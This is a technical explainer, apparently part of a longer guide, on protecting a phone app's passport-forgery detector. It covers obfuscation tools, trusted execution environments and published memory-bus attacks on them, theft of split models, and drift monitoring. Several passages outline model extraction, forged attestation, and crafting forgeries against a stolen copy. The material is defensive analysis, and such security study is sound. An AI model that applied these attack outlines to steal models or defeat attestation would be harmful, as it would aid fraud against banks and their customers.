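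The NeuroShield figure comes from Zhong and colleagues' paper, not from a new run of the tool, and it is hard to reproduce. Averaging NeuroShield's rates for image and language models gives 25.1%, while counting all the functions together gives 44.0%. More importantly for the document checker, NeuroShield's rate for image models alone was 3.0%, so FLOB's advantage across the mixed set of models may not exist for a network like ResNet18.

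FLOB made the models about 62 times slower on average when it protected every floating-point operation, and about 40 times slower when it protected a tenth of them. Protecting 90% fewer operations therefore reduced the slowdown by only about a third. For the group of models that includes ResNet, Hu and colleagues report that full protection made them 97 to 134 times slower. ResNet18 took 15.62 milliseconds on a powerful desktop processor without FLOB, so it would take about 1.5 to 2.1 seconds with full protection. A phone would probably take longer.

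The 4.51% also comes from an attack that wasn't designed for FLOB. BTD mainly analyses floating-point calculations, and FLOB replaces these with operations on long whole numbers. But in Hu and colleagues' example, the disguised addition takes two ordinary floating-point numbers and returns one, so an attacker could ignore the steps in between and compare inputs with outputs. If 3.75 and 1.5 give 5.25, and a few other pairs also give their sums, the operation is almost certainly addition.

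The researchers tested three tools for simplifying MBA on 200 expressions from the models. With FLOB's mildest settings, the best tool, GAMBA, solved 64.7%, while XSMIR, which compares inputs with outputs, solved 36.2%. GAMBA's success rate fell as the settings became stronger. These tools were built for whole-number code, so versions adapted to FLOB might do better.

Hu and colleagues left out NeuroScope because its published software lacked instructions and the Glow compiler is no longer maintained. They expect FLOB's complex memory use to hinder NeuroScope, which is plausible but untested. They also report no tests with AI agents, which could write a tool to recognise FLOB's conversions and then run an existing decompiler on the simplified result.

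### What a stolen model is used for

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on attacks on, and defences for, models that run on users' devices. About half of the defence papers concern intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attack papers. Roughly a third of the attack papers cover adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers does.

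These are shares of papers, so they don't show which attacks are most common in practice. The review covers only work on devices, while adversarial training and similar defences apply to models anywhere. Still, most of the defences above share this bias towards stopping a competitor from copying the model. A forger instead wants to find changes that get an altered passport accepted, and can look for them by trial and error in the app.

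### The choice for the phone app

The company's choice of ResNet18 weakens any defence that hides the structure. Zhong and colleagues count a function as recovered when the attacker has identified its operator and dimensions, and both are public for ResNet18. Its first layer has 64 filters, each covering three colours and 7 by 7 pixels, for a total of 64 × 3 × 7 × 7 = 9,408 weights. TVM stores all the parameters in one continuous block, which a forger could try to divide using the known layer sizes.

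The compiler may have rearranged the weights, but the forger can test each guess at their original order by comparing the copy's outputs with the app's. The public ResNet18 file would also help, because further training often changes its weights only slightly. The company should therefore treat a recovery rate of 3% as a sign that existing tools fail, not as the share of the model that a forger can steal.

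The network takes 340 of the 400 milliseconds the app spends on each photograph. The table applies slowdowns measured on PCs and servers to those 340 milliseconds, and the slowdowns may differ on a phone.

| Protection | Slowdown of the network | Added time per photograph | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelObfuscator | About 1% | About 4 ms | Names and structure in a model file |
| NeuroShield | 23% | 78 ms | Operators in a compiled model |
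| FLOB, every operation | 97 to 134 times as long | 33 to 45 s | Floating-point arithmetic |

FLOB is too slow for an app that should answer while the customer waits. A plain model file is too easy to steal, and encrypting it doesn't protect it from people who run the app. The best of these options is to compile the model and apply NeuroShield's changes with the wider ranges. The engineers then have to repeat the comparison of phone and server on 20,000 photographs, because a false path can change a verdict. Without the wider ranges, about 18 of those photographs would take a false path if the rate were the same as the ResNet's.

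Before relying on the protection, the company should have testers attack it, and should tell them that the model is a ResNet18. The testers need genuine passport photographs, a current AI agent, a debugger and a decompiler that reads ARM code. Their goal is to copy the model closely enough that forgeries made by using PGD on the copy also pass the server's check. As in the test of the obfuscated code, a second team should attack a build without the protection, to show whether NeuroShield is worth the extra 78 milliseconds per photograph. If either team succeeds within a few days, the company should not include the server's model in the app.

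## Running the model in protected hardware or on a server

Software protection leaves the document checker's parameters in memory that the phone's owner can read. The company can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the phone or a rented server, or keep the model off the phone.

### How a TEE keeps a model secret

Suppose the company rents a server and wants to hide the model's parameters from the cloud provider's staff. It stores the encrypted model there and keeps the key on a separate machine, the key server.

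1. **Isolate the memory.** The processor reserves memory for the document checker and stops all other software from reading it. This includes the operating system and the hypervisor, which divides one computer into several virtual machines.
2. **Encrypt the memory.** A circuit in the processor encrypts whatever goes to the memory chips, using a key that the hypervisor never has.
3. **Measure the code.** The hardware calculates a hash of the software as it loads.
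4. **Attest.** The processor signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The signed statement includes a random number from the key server, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
5. **Release the model key.** The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved release. If both are right, it sends the key in a form that only this TEE can decrypt.
6. **Run the model.** The document checker decrypts its parameters inside the protected memory.

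Steps 4 and 5 are called remote attestation. If an administrator adds a line of code that copies the parameters to disk, the hash changes and the key server does not send the key.

Protected hardware guards the model against the provider's administrators, malware on the host and other customers of the same machine, but not against people who send queries or against flaws in the approved code. For example, a fraudster who exploits a flaw in the image decoder gets inside the protected area. Someone with a stolen login to the key server could also add a malicious program to the approved list, so two people should have to approve any change to that list.

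The host may also learn something from the pattern of memory accesses. AMD's *TDXRay* describes a research tool that traces these patterns in virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX. AMD considers such techniques outside the threat model of SEV-SNP, its equivalent of TDX.

### What an attacker learns from a split model

The safest design puts the whole model inside the TEE, but this can be slow. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, ran ResNet18 on a desktop computer with SGX, an older Intel TEE. The model processed 7.67 images a second inside the TEE and about 289 on an unprotected graphics card.

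Many researchers have therefore split the model, keeping some layers in the TEE and running the rest on an ordinary processor. *Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019) found that the last layers memorise the most about the training data, and that running those layers in TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, added little time, memory or power use.

Zhang and colleagues tested five such splits. Their attacker downloads the public version of the model, copies in the exposed weights and trains the result on the victim's outputs for a set of queries less than 1% the size of the training set. The table gives averages for ResNet18 over four image datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of membership inference, where guessing gives 50%.

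| Inside the TEE | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 73.0% |
| Last layer | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| First four layers | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Largest 1% of the weights | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| Random 20% of layers, with the others disguised | 82.3% | 60.1% |
| Non-linear layers, with the others disguised | 86.0% | 72.7% |
| Separately trained slices (TEESlice) | 30.9% | 50.0% |
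| Whole model | 25.6% | 50.0% |

The first five splits fail because training on private data changes every layer, so the exposed layers also contain private information. An attacker can use the public model as a good starting point for recovering the hidden layers. Moving more layers into the TEE improves protection only slowly. When the researchers hid ResNet18's layers from the last one backwards, they had to put the entire model inside the TEE to match full protection against theft on three of the four datasets.

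TEESlice, Zhang and colleagues' own design, splits the model before training instead of after. The engineers leave a public ResNet18 unchanged and train small extra layers, called slices, on the private data. The slices and the public model's non-linear layers run in the TEE, and the graphics card runs the rest. For ResNet18, this protected against theft as well as running the whole model in the TEE, with only 4% to 5% of the model's calculation done there.

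The TEE also has to hide the values it sends to the graphics card, so it adds a random mask to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 3, the real input is 5 and the mask is 9. The graphics card receives 14 and returns 42. The TEE subtracts 3 × 9 = 27, which it calculated beforehand, and gets 15, the right answer. The real system works with remainders after division by a large prime, so that nothing about the input can be learned from the masked number.

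A compromised graphics card could return wrong results, so the TEE checks them. For a layer that multiplies an input h by a matrix W, the TEE picks a random vector s and calculates Ws in advance. It then checks whether the returned result, multiplied by s, equals h multiplied by Ws. This takes far less computation than repeating the layer.

TEESlice processed 47 to 65 images a second. With ResNet18, its accuracy was 1.8 percentage points lower than the original model's on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 points lower on CIFAR-100, but 1.3 points higher on a dataset of faces. In a further test with up to 30,000 queries, the attacker did about equally well against TEESlice and a fully protected model, so the split seems to leak little extra information.

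Splits designed for language models have similar weaknesses. A mask is safe only if the TEE uses it once, because anyone who sees two values with the same mask can compute their difference. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) presents an algebraic attack that combines several queries to defeat systems that save time by preparing their masking noise in advance.

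Other designs disguise the exposed weights by reordering and rescaling them. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack that undoes this by matching the disguised columns with those of a public model. ArrowCloak adds another mask, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports recovering the weights without any queries. That attack starts from the victim's public base model, as a forger could with ResNet18.

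### Confidential computing on data-centre GPUs

Nvidia's H100 was the company's first graphics processor (GPU) with its own protected mode, which makes it possible to protect an entire large model. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this mode works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Both need attestation. Intel's verification service checks the CPU's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia.

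According to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the system on the newer B200 encrypts data copied between CPU and GPU, commands sent to the GPU, and traffic between GPUs. They also describe data in the GPU's own memory as encrypted. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, point out that code and data in GPU memory must be unencrypted for the GPU to use them. In their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they add that the H100 encrypts the content of commands but not the information that organises their queue.

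How much protection slows a model depends heavily on the workload. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. The H100 figures in the table come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), except those for model swapping, which come from *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025).

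| Workload | GPU | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, tuned software | B200 | Under 1% of throughput |
| Language model on four or eight GPUs, tuned software | B200 | About 1.5% or 3% of throughput |
| Language model on one GPU, standard software | B200 | About 35% to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10% to 13% |
| Mistral-7B, a small language model | H100 | About 21% more delay |
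| Qwen3-30B, a larger one | H100 | About 27% to 30% more delay |
| Several models swapped in and out of memory | H100 | 31% to 41% less throughput |

Most of the slowdown comes from communication. Asad and Grunseid found that protection added about 12 microseconds to each command sent to a single GPU. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection lengthened the step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software recorded all the commands and sent them as one, the step took 2.5 milliseconds without protection and 2.6 with it.

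None of these tests used a small image classifier. If ResNet18 needed 70 commands per photograph, the extra time would be less than a millisecond, which no customer would notice.

Nvidia's threat model includes an attacker who taps the link between CPU and GPU or removes the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, it leaves out denial of service and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. The GPU's protection also depends on the CPU's, so anyone who breaks into the protected virtual machine defeats the GPU's protection as well.

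### The physical attacks on memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on that CPU protection. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots.

| Attack | Access and equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Brief access to the motherboard; a device costing under €50; DDR4 memory | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP |
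| WireTap | Access to the memory slots; up to about $1,000 of equipment; DDR4 memory | Intel SGX secrets, including attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Access to the memory slots and control of the operating system; under $1,000 of equipment; DDR5 memory | Attestation keys for Intel SGX and TDX; signing keys inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine |

The cost figure for Battering RAM comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team behind the attack works, and the list of affected systems comes from The Hacker News (2025). Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the equipment for the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000.

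All three exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, in Battering RAM and TEE.fail, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that Intel gave this up to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. It adds that, according to Intel, a microcode update can't fix current processors.

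A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen model because its holder can sign false statements for machines with no protection. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU workloads outside any TEE and still passed Nvidia's attestation, partly by presenting evidence from a different computer. The document checker's key server would have sent its model key to a machine that passed attestation this way. The same forgery would undermine provenance records made in protected hardware.

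The manufacturers replied that such attacks are out of scope. Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public vulnerability catalogue. It recommended an integrity mode on newer Xeon processors, which helps against attacks like Battering RAM but presumably does little against the other two, since they only read memory traffic. Intel takes the same position on DDR5 in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) or in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its reply to several of the Battering RAM researchers.

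That position is defensible for a guarded data centre, but customers then depend on the provider's guards as well as on the hardware. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* estimates that the TEE.fail attack takes 15 minutes once someone has access, so a dishonest technician could carry it out.

Later findings weaken the case for relying on guards alone. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The company's key server should therefore refuse Milan processors. AMD does sometimes fix flaws outside its threat model. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that needs physical access.

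Attestation normally shows what kind of processor is running the code, but not where the processor is. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying the location or accepting only particular processors known to be in secure places. Intel says platform owners can use certificates to show which machines they control. A company deploying a model can use this to release the model key only to its chosen provider's machines.

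### App, phone TEE or server

A model is harder to protect on a phone than on a server, because the phone's owner has unlimited physical access to the hardware. The attacks above targeted server processors, so they aren't direct evidence about phones, but they show how much TEEs can depend on keeping attackers away from the hardware. Phone makers also usually control which programs may run in the protected area, so the company would need their cooperation.

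The network takes 340 of the unprotected app's 400 milliseconds per photograph, and the software protections raise the total to about 514. If a phone's protected area makes the network k times slower, the app without those measures takes

60 + 340 × k milliseconds.

Based on the desktop ratios from Zhang and colleagues, running the whole model in a TEE would take about 13 seconds, and TEESlice would take 1.6 to 2.2 seconds. These estimates are rough because the ratios compare a TEE with a desktop graphics card.

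If the model runs on a server, the app can crop and scale the photograph and send only the 224-by-224 picture that ResNet18 needs. The picture is about 150 kilobytes uncompressed, so sending it takes 0.12 seconds at an assumed 10 megabits a second. Preparation takes another 60 milliseconds, the network round trip an assumed 100 milliseconds, and running the model inside an SGX-like TEE 130 milliseconds, for a total of about 0.4 seconds. At one megabit a second, the total would be about 1.5 seconds.

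| | Compiled in the app | Phone's protected area | Server only, in a TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | About 0.5 s | About 2 s split, perhaps 13 s whole | About 0.4 s on a good connection |
| Privacy | Discarded photographs stay on the phone | Discarded photographs stay on the phone | Every photograph leaves the phone |
| Works offline | First verdict only | First verdict only | No |
| Main cost | Protection and tests for each release | Separate work for each type of phone | Servers and a key server |
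| Remaining route to theft | Reading the parameters as the app runs | Unlimited queries; flaws in the phone's hardware | Queries through the API; stolen logins; attacks inside the data centre |

Tsiatsikas and colleagues name faster responses and greater privacy as the main benefits of running models on the device. Both benefits are small here because the server responds about as quickly and the bank needs the final photograph anyway. Being able to run the model offline would also help little, since an applicant needs a connection to open an account.

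A model this small also needs little server capacity. If each of the 50,000 daily checks involved three attempts, the server would receive 150,000 photographs a day, or 1.7 a second. The 2023 desktop could handle more than four times that rate with the whole model inside its TEE, though larger pictures would slow it down.

The company should therefore keep the document checker on the server. The app can contain a small separate model that detects blur, glare and missing corners. Engineers should train this model without the labels for altered documents, so that a forger who copies it learns nothing about how the server detects forgeries. A company whose customers need offline verdicts, such as border officers in remote places, would have to use one of the other two designs and assume that someone will eventually copy the model.

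## Monitoring a deployed model for drift and lost accuracy

The document checker can become less accurate even if its parameters stay the same. People buy new phones, governments redesign passports and forgers find new methods, so the photographs that arrive a year after release differ from those in the training set. Much of this drift is harmless, and the hard part of monitoring is working out which changes reduce accuracy.

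### Three kinds of drift

Let X be a photograph and Y the correct answer, genuine or altered. Feature drift is a change in P(X), how often each kind of photograph arrives. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each answer for a given photograph. Label drift is a change in P(Y), the proportions of genuine and altered photographs. The survey *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) uses the first two terms, and the literature review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) uses the third.

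New phone cameras change P(X). They don't change whether a passport is genuine, so accuracy falls only if the model handles the new pictures badly. A slightly sharper camera probably won't reduce accuracy, but one that brightens colours far beyond anything in the training photographs may cause errors.

If forgery rises from one document in 500 to one in 100, P(Y) changes. If the detection and false-positive rates stay the same, precision improves from 16% to 49%, but the number of forgeries that pass rises from 5 to 25 a day.

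A new passport design can change P(Y | X). Suppose a country moves the holder's portrait from the left of the page to the right. Before the change, a portrait on the right was a sure sign of tampering, and the model learned that rule, so it now rejects genuine passports. A new forging method can instead make the model accept forgeries, because the altered documents may look just like the genuine ones it has always correctly accepted.

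Some drift comes from a mistake in the pipeline. If an app update crops photographs too tightly, the model's inputs change even though the customers and their passports haven't. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* calls this unnatural drift. Retraining would be the wrong response, since the engineers can repair the app.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index, or PSI, compares how a measurement spreads over a set of bins in two periods. If q is a bin's share in the reference period and p its share now, the index is

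PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q),

where Σ means adding up the results for all bins. Suppose the engineers measure the brightness of each photograph and choose four bins that each held 25% of the photographs at release.

| Brightness | At release | Now | (p − q) × ln(p / q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkest | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| Fairly dark | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Fairly bright | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Brightest | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |

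The total is 0.23, just under the customary alarm level of 0.25. That level comes from credit scoring, where banks check whether today's applicants resemble those whose data was used to build the scoring model. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) trace this rule of thumb to an author named Lewis. Under this rule, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one.

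The rule does not account for the number of bins or records. With four bins and a fixed reference, chance alone pushes the PSI above roughly 7.8/n in one period out of 20, where n is the number of current records. With 31 photographs, this threshold is about 0.25, so the alarm could easily be noise. With the 50,000 photographs of a normal day, it is about 0.00016, so a PSI of 0.23 is far above what chance would produce. The index also becomes infinite if a bin that used to hold records is now empty.

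The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the order of the bins, or of the individual values. It adds up the shares from the lowest value upwards and takes the largest gap between the two running totals:

D = max |F(now) − F(reference)|.

In the example, the running totals are 25, 50, 75 and 100% at release and 40, 70, 90 and 100% now. The largest gap is 20 percentage points, so D is 0.2. The test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing had changed.

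Both methods handle one measurement at a time, and a photograph has no single number that captures its content. Engineers can instead take the 512 numbers that ResNet18 produces just before its last layer, known as learned features, and compare whole sets of them. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, does this with a similarity score k, which is 1 for two identical photographs and approaches 0 for very different ones. If a and a′ are reference photographs and b and b′ are current ones, then

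MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b).

If photographs within each period have an average similarity of 0.8 and photographs from different periods 0.7, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. Without drift, it would be close to zero. To judge whether the 0.2 could be due to chance, the engineers mix the two sets, split them at random many times and count how often a split gives 0.2 or more.

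Detecting drift takes a fair number of images. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) artificially raised the proportion of male patients in sets of hospital chest X-rays. With 500 images in each set, their MMD test never came near significance. With 4,000, it detected an increase of 40%. The document checker receives 4,000 photographs in about two hours, but a small clinic might need months to collect that many images.

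None of these distances measures accuracy. Guillory, Shankar and Ebrahimi (2021) found in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* that MMD and another common distance did not give reliable estimates of a classifier's accuracy on the changed data.

### How drift alarms mislead

Suppose the company tracks 200 features and tests each one every day at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 tests a day will raise an alarm. Engineers who get this many false alarms will soon ignore them. The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% per test. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, but the company will also take longer to notice real changes.

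A stricter level doesn't help against differences that are real but trivial. For two windows of n records each, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raises an alarm at the 5% level when D exceeds about

1.36 × √(2 / n).

With a million records per window, that is 0.002. The document checker collects a million photographs in 20 days, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points in the share of dark ones is too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a similar example from banking. With 100,000 customers, the test rejects the hypothesis of stability when the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%.

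The company should therefore also set a minimum size for a difference, and require it to last several days. du Pisanie and colleagues propose a measure of effect size that doesn't grow with the number of records, and suggest an alarm level of 0.1. The change from 50% to 50.5% gives 0.01, far below that level. The four brightness bins give 0.23, well above it, although their PSI stayed just under its own alarm level. The level of 0.1 is another rule of thumb, based on simulated data, so the disagreement mainly shows how much an alarm depends on the choice of threshold.

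Averages can also hide a serious failure. If a country's passports make up 0.5% of the photographs, the model could get every one wrong and overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point. The engineers need separate figures for each document type and each common phone model, which multiplies the number of tests again. A reasonable compromise is to test the 20 or so largest groups strictly and look at the rest once a month.

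### Audit samples when the answers come late

The direct way to detect lost accuracy is to compare the model's verdicts with the correct answers, but the document checker rarely gets those answers. A bank may discover a forged passport only weeks after opening the account, or may never discover it.

A statement by several radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, suggests checking a deployed tool's accuracy against the radiologist's final report, as a substitute for the correct answer. This doesn't work for images that software reports without a radiologist. For these, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software called normal, and it considers incident reports too few to rely on.

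The number of labels an audit needs follows from the size of the fall it should detect. To notice a fall in accuracy from p₀ to p₁ with 80% probability, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, an audit needs about

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

labels. For a fall from 95% to 93%, n is about 820. With 200 labels, the chance of noticing it is little more than a third.

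For the document checker, the 95% is the share of altered documents it catches, so the audit needs 820 altered documents. Only one photograph in 500 shows an altered document, so a purely random sample would have to contain 410,000 photographs, more than eight days of the company's entire traffic. Keeping a stock of altered specimens and photographing 820 of them each month with the phones customers now use takes much less work. This checks whether new cameras have made the model worse at catching known kinds of forgery.

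Specimens can't reveal a forging method that the company doesn't know about. To find one, reviewers have to check real documents that the model passed, of which only about one in 10,000 is forged. A random sample of 1,000 would contain a forgery in only about one audit in ten. Reviewers can improve their chances by checking, say, one in 10 of the passed documents with borderline scores and one in 1,000 of the others. To estimate the total number of forgeries, they then count each one they find as 10 or 1,000, depending on which group it came from. This weighting keeps the estimate unbiased but makes it vary a lot between audits.

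A slow decline in accuracy may stay below the alarm level in every audit. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can detect it by adding up the small shortfalls from successive audits. Suppose engineers expect an error rate of 5%, tolerate one extra percentage point and set the alarm at a sum of four points. An audit with a 7% error rate adds one point to the sum, while a rate below 6% lowers the sum, though never below zero. Medical researchers have applied such charts to both inputs and accuracy, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*.

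### Estimating accuracy without labels

A classifier gives a confidence, such as 90%, with each prediction. If its confidence is well calibrated, nine in ten of the predictions made with 90% confidence are right, so the average confidence over a day's photographs estimates that day's accuracy.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) presents average thresholded confidence, a variant that tolerates poor calibration. Suppose the model is right on 950 of 1,000 labelled photographs. The engineers find the level that the model's confidence exceeds on exactly 950 of them, perhaps 0.62. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on only 930 of the next 1,000 unlabelled photographs, the estimated accuracy is 93%. Guillory and colleagues' method instead uses the fall in average confidence, and it cut the estimation error by more than 46% compared with other methods on several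 difficult image datasets.

Another approach estimates current accuracy by reweighting old labeled examples to match the new mix of inputs. Suppose the model was right on 98% of photographs from older phones and 90% of those from newer ones, and each group made up half of the traffic. Its accuracy was then 94%. If 80% of photographs now come from newer phones, the estimate becomes 0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 90% = 91.6%.

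Such estimates commonly assume that P(Y | X) hasn't changed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* shows that no method works in general without some assumption about the classifier or the type of shift.

The redesigned passport violates the assumption. Suppose 1,000 of these passports arrive each day and the model rejects all of them with 99% confidence. The confidence-based estimate stays high while true accuracy falls by about two percentage points. The number of flagged photographs is a cruder signal, but it helps here because it jumps from about 594 a day to about 1,580.

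A new forging method might leave no such trace. If 30 of the day's 100 altered documents use it and all of them pass, the number of flags falls by about 28, little more than the normal day-to-day variation. If the model is confident in these wrong predictions, its confidence scores won't reveal the problem either. A deliberate attack can therefore look like drift or cause no noticeable change.

A second, independent model can help somewhat in estimating a deployed model's accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that drift makes estimates based on a model's own outputs less reliable by amplifying the model's biases. Its method combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and measures how well the original agrees with the combination. In its developers' tests, this gave better estimates than earlier methods.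 If both models share a blind spot, such as a kind of passport neither has seen, their agreement is only weak evidence that the original model is accurate.

### What happened to models in use

The widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022). They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs, they trained models on a year of data, tested them on later periods and compared the errors. The models predicted quantities rather than categories, and none was in use. The review *High Time for Pathology AI* rightly warns against reading the 91% as the share of deployed medical tools that will degrade.

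In the experiment by Vela and colleagues, some models stayed accurate for years while their data drifted, and others failed on data with no abrupt change. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then rapidly got worse, while a simple linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. In some cases the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues conclude that data drift alone can't explain failures or tell engineers when to check a model. However, they deliberately excluded datasets with sudden jumps, which a drift detector should find most easily.

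Evidence from systems in real use is scarcer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) reports on four clinical systems at one large healthcare organisation. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds for 18 to 24 months. The table gives two measures before release and after the first six months of use. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the leakage test, here shows how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it. The calibration slope is 1 when the predicted risks are spread correctly, and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low.

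| System | AUROC before | AUROC later | Slope before | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT and MR images | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

All four systems got worse, though the change in AUROC for diagnostic support is small enough to be due to chance. Monitoring AUROC alone would have missed the early decline. In the first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01 for the deterioration and sepsis systems, while their calibration slopes dropped to 0.88 and 0.86. By then, a hospital that calls a doctor whenever the predicted risk exceeds a fixed level would have been acting on distorted risk estimates.

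The loss of calibration followed missing inputs and late data much more closely than it followed changes in patients' age, sex or mix of cases, which explained little of it. In the deterioration and sepsis systems, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms staff had not yet completed. Missing and late data can be detected immediately, whereas the true outcome took one to three days to arrive for deterioration and two to eight weeks for diagnostic support.

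Kopanitsa worked alone, with data that outsiders can't check, and the results are correlations. The study also excluded systems that engineers had retrained or adjusted, so it provides no evidence about well-maintained ones. Still, the finding suggests that a simple first step for the document checker is to record how many photographs arrive cropped, blurred, delayed or without information about the phone.

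Data can also drift without a measurable drop in a model's average performance, as in the chest X-ray study by Kore and colleagues. The study followed 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group through the arrival of COVID-19. An MMD test on image features and model outputs detected the first wave, with some delay, while the model's average AUROC hardly changed. Retraining at every drift alarm would have brought no measurable gain. But the average may have hidden changes for individual diseases. In a further test, with more patients from one hospital site, averaged scores changed by less than 3%, and the drift was more likely to show in the scores for individual diseases.

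Other systems have held steady on average. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic system whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 over 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. The same review cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024, mostly without continuous drift detection. Many failures may therefore have gone unrecorded. These studies support checking accuracy on a schedule, whether or not a drift alarm has gone off. They don't show how often input drift predicts lost accuracy.

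*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST, the US standards institute, reaches a similarly cautious position. It draws on a review of 87 papers and the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants complained that there were no trusted standards for monitoring, too few reliable correct answers to compare model outputs with, and no agreed way to set baselines and alarm levels. The report documents opinions and doesn't measure how common these problems are, but it is good evidence that the field has no settled method a company could copy.

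### When there is no single right answer

Suppose the company adds an assistant, built on a language model, that explains to applicants why their photograph failed. Many different replies would be acceptable, so the engineers can't compare each one with a stored answer. They can measure several other things:

- **Checkable properties.** A program can test whether the reply gives the reason in the server's log, uses the applicant's language and avoids details that would help a forger.
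- **Ratings by another model.** A second language model, known as a judge, scores replies against written criteria.
- **Ratings by people.** Reviewers score a random sample, including some replies that the judge has already scored.
- **Results.** The log shows how many applicants succeed with their next photograph.

A judge's mistakes can make a decline look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. If the share of good replies falls from 90% to 80%, the share the judge accepts falls from 87.5% to 80%, so a loss of ten percentage points looks like a loss of 7.5. The company can correct for this by using the reviewers' sample to estimate the judge's two error rates. The company also has to keep the judge's version fixed, or a change in the judge will look like a change in the assistant.

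Language models can also give different replies to the same question. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested three models on the same X-ray cases twice, a month apart. For ChatGPT-5.2, eight correct answers became wrong and four wrong ones became correct. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 answers got worse and 19 got better. Many individual answers changed, but no model showed a statistically significant shift in one direction. The engineers should therefore put each test question to the assistant several times before and after an update and compare the spread of scores, because a single reply from each side can't distinguish drift from ordinary variation.

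User feedback is easy to collect but biased. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. A sudden rise in complaints deserves attention, but the share of satisfied respondents is a poor estimate of quality.

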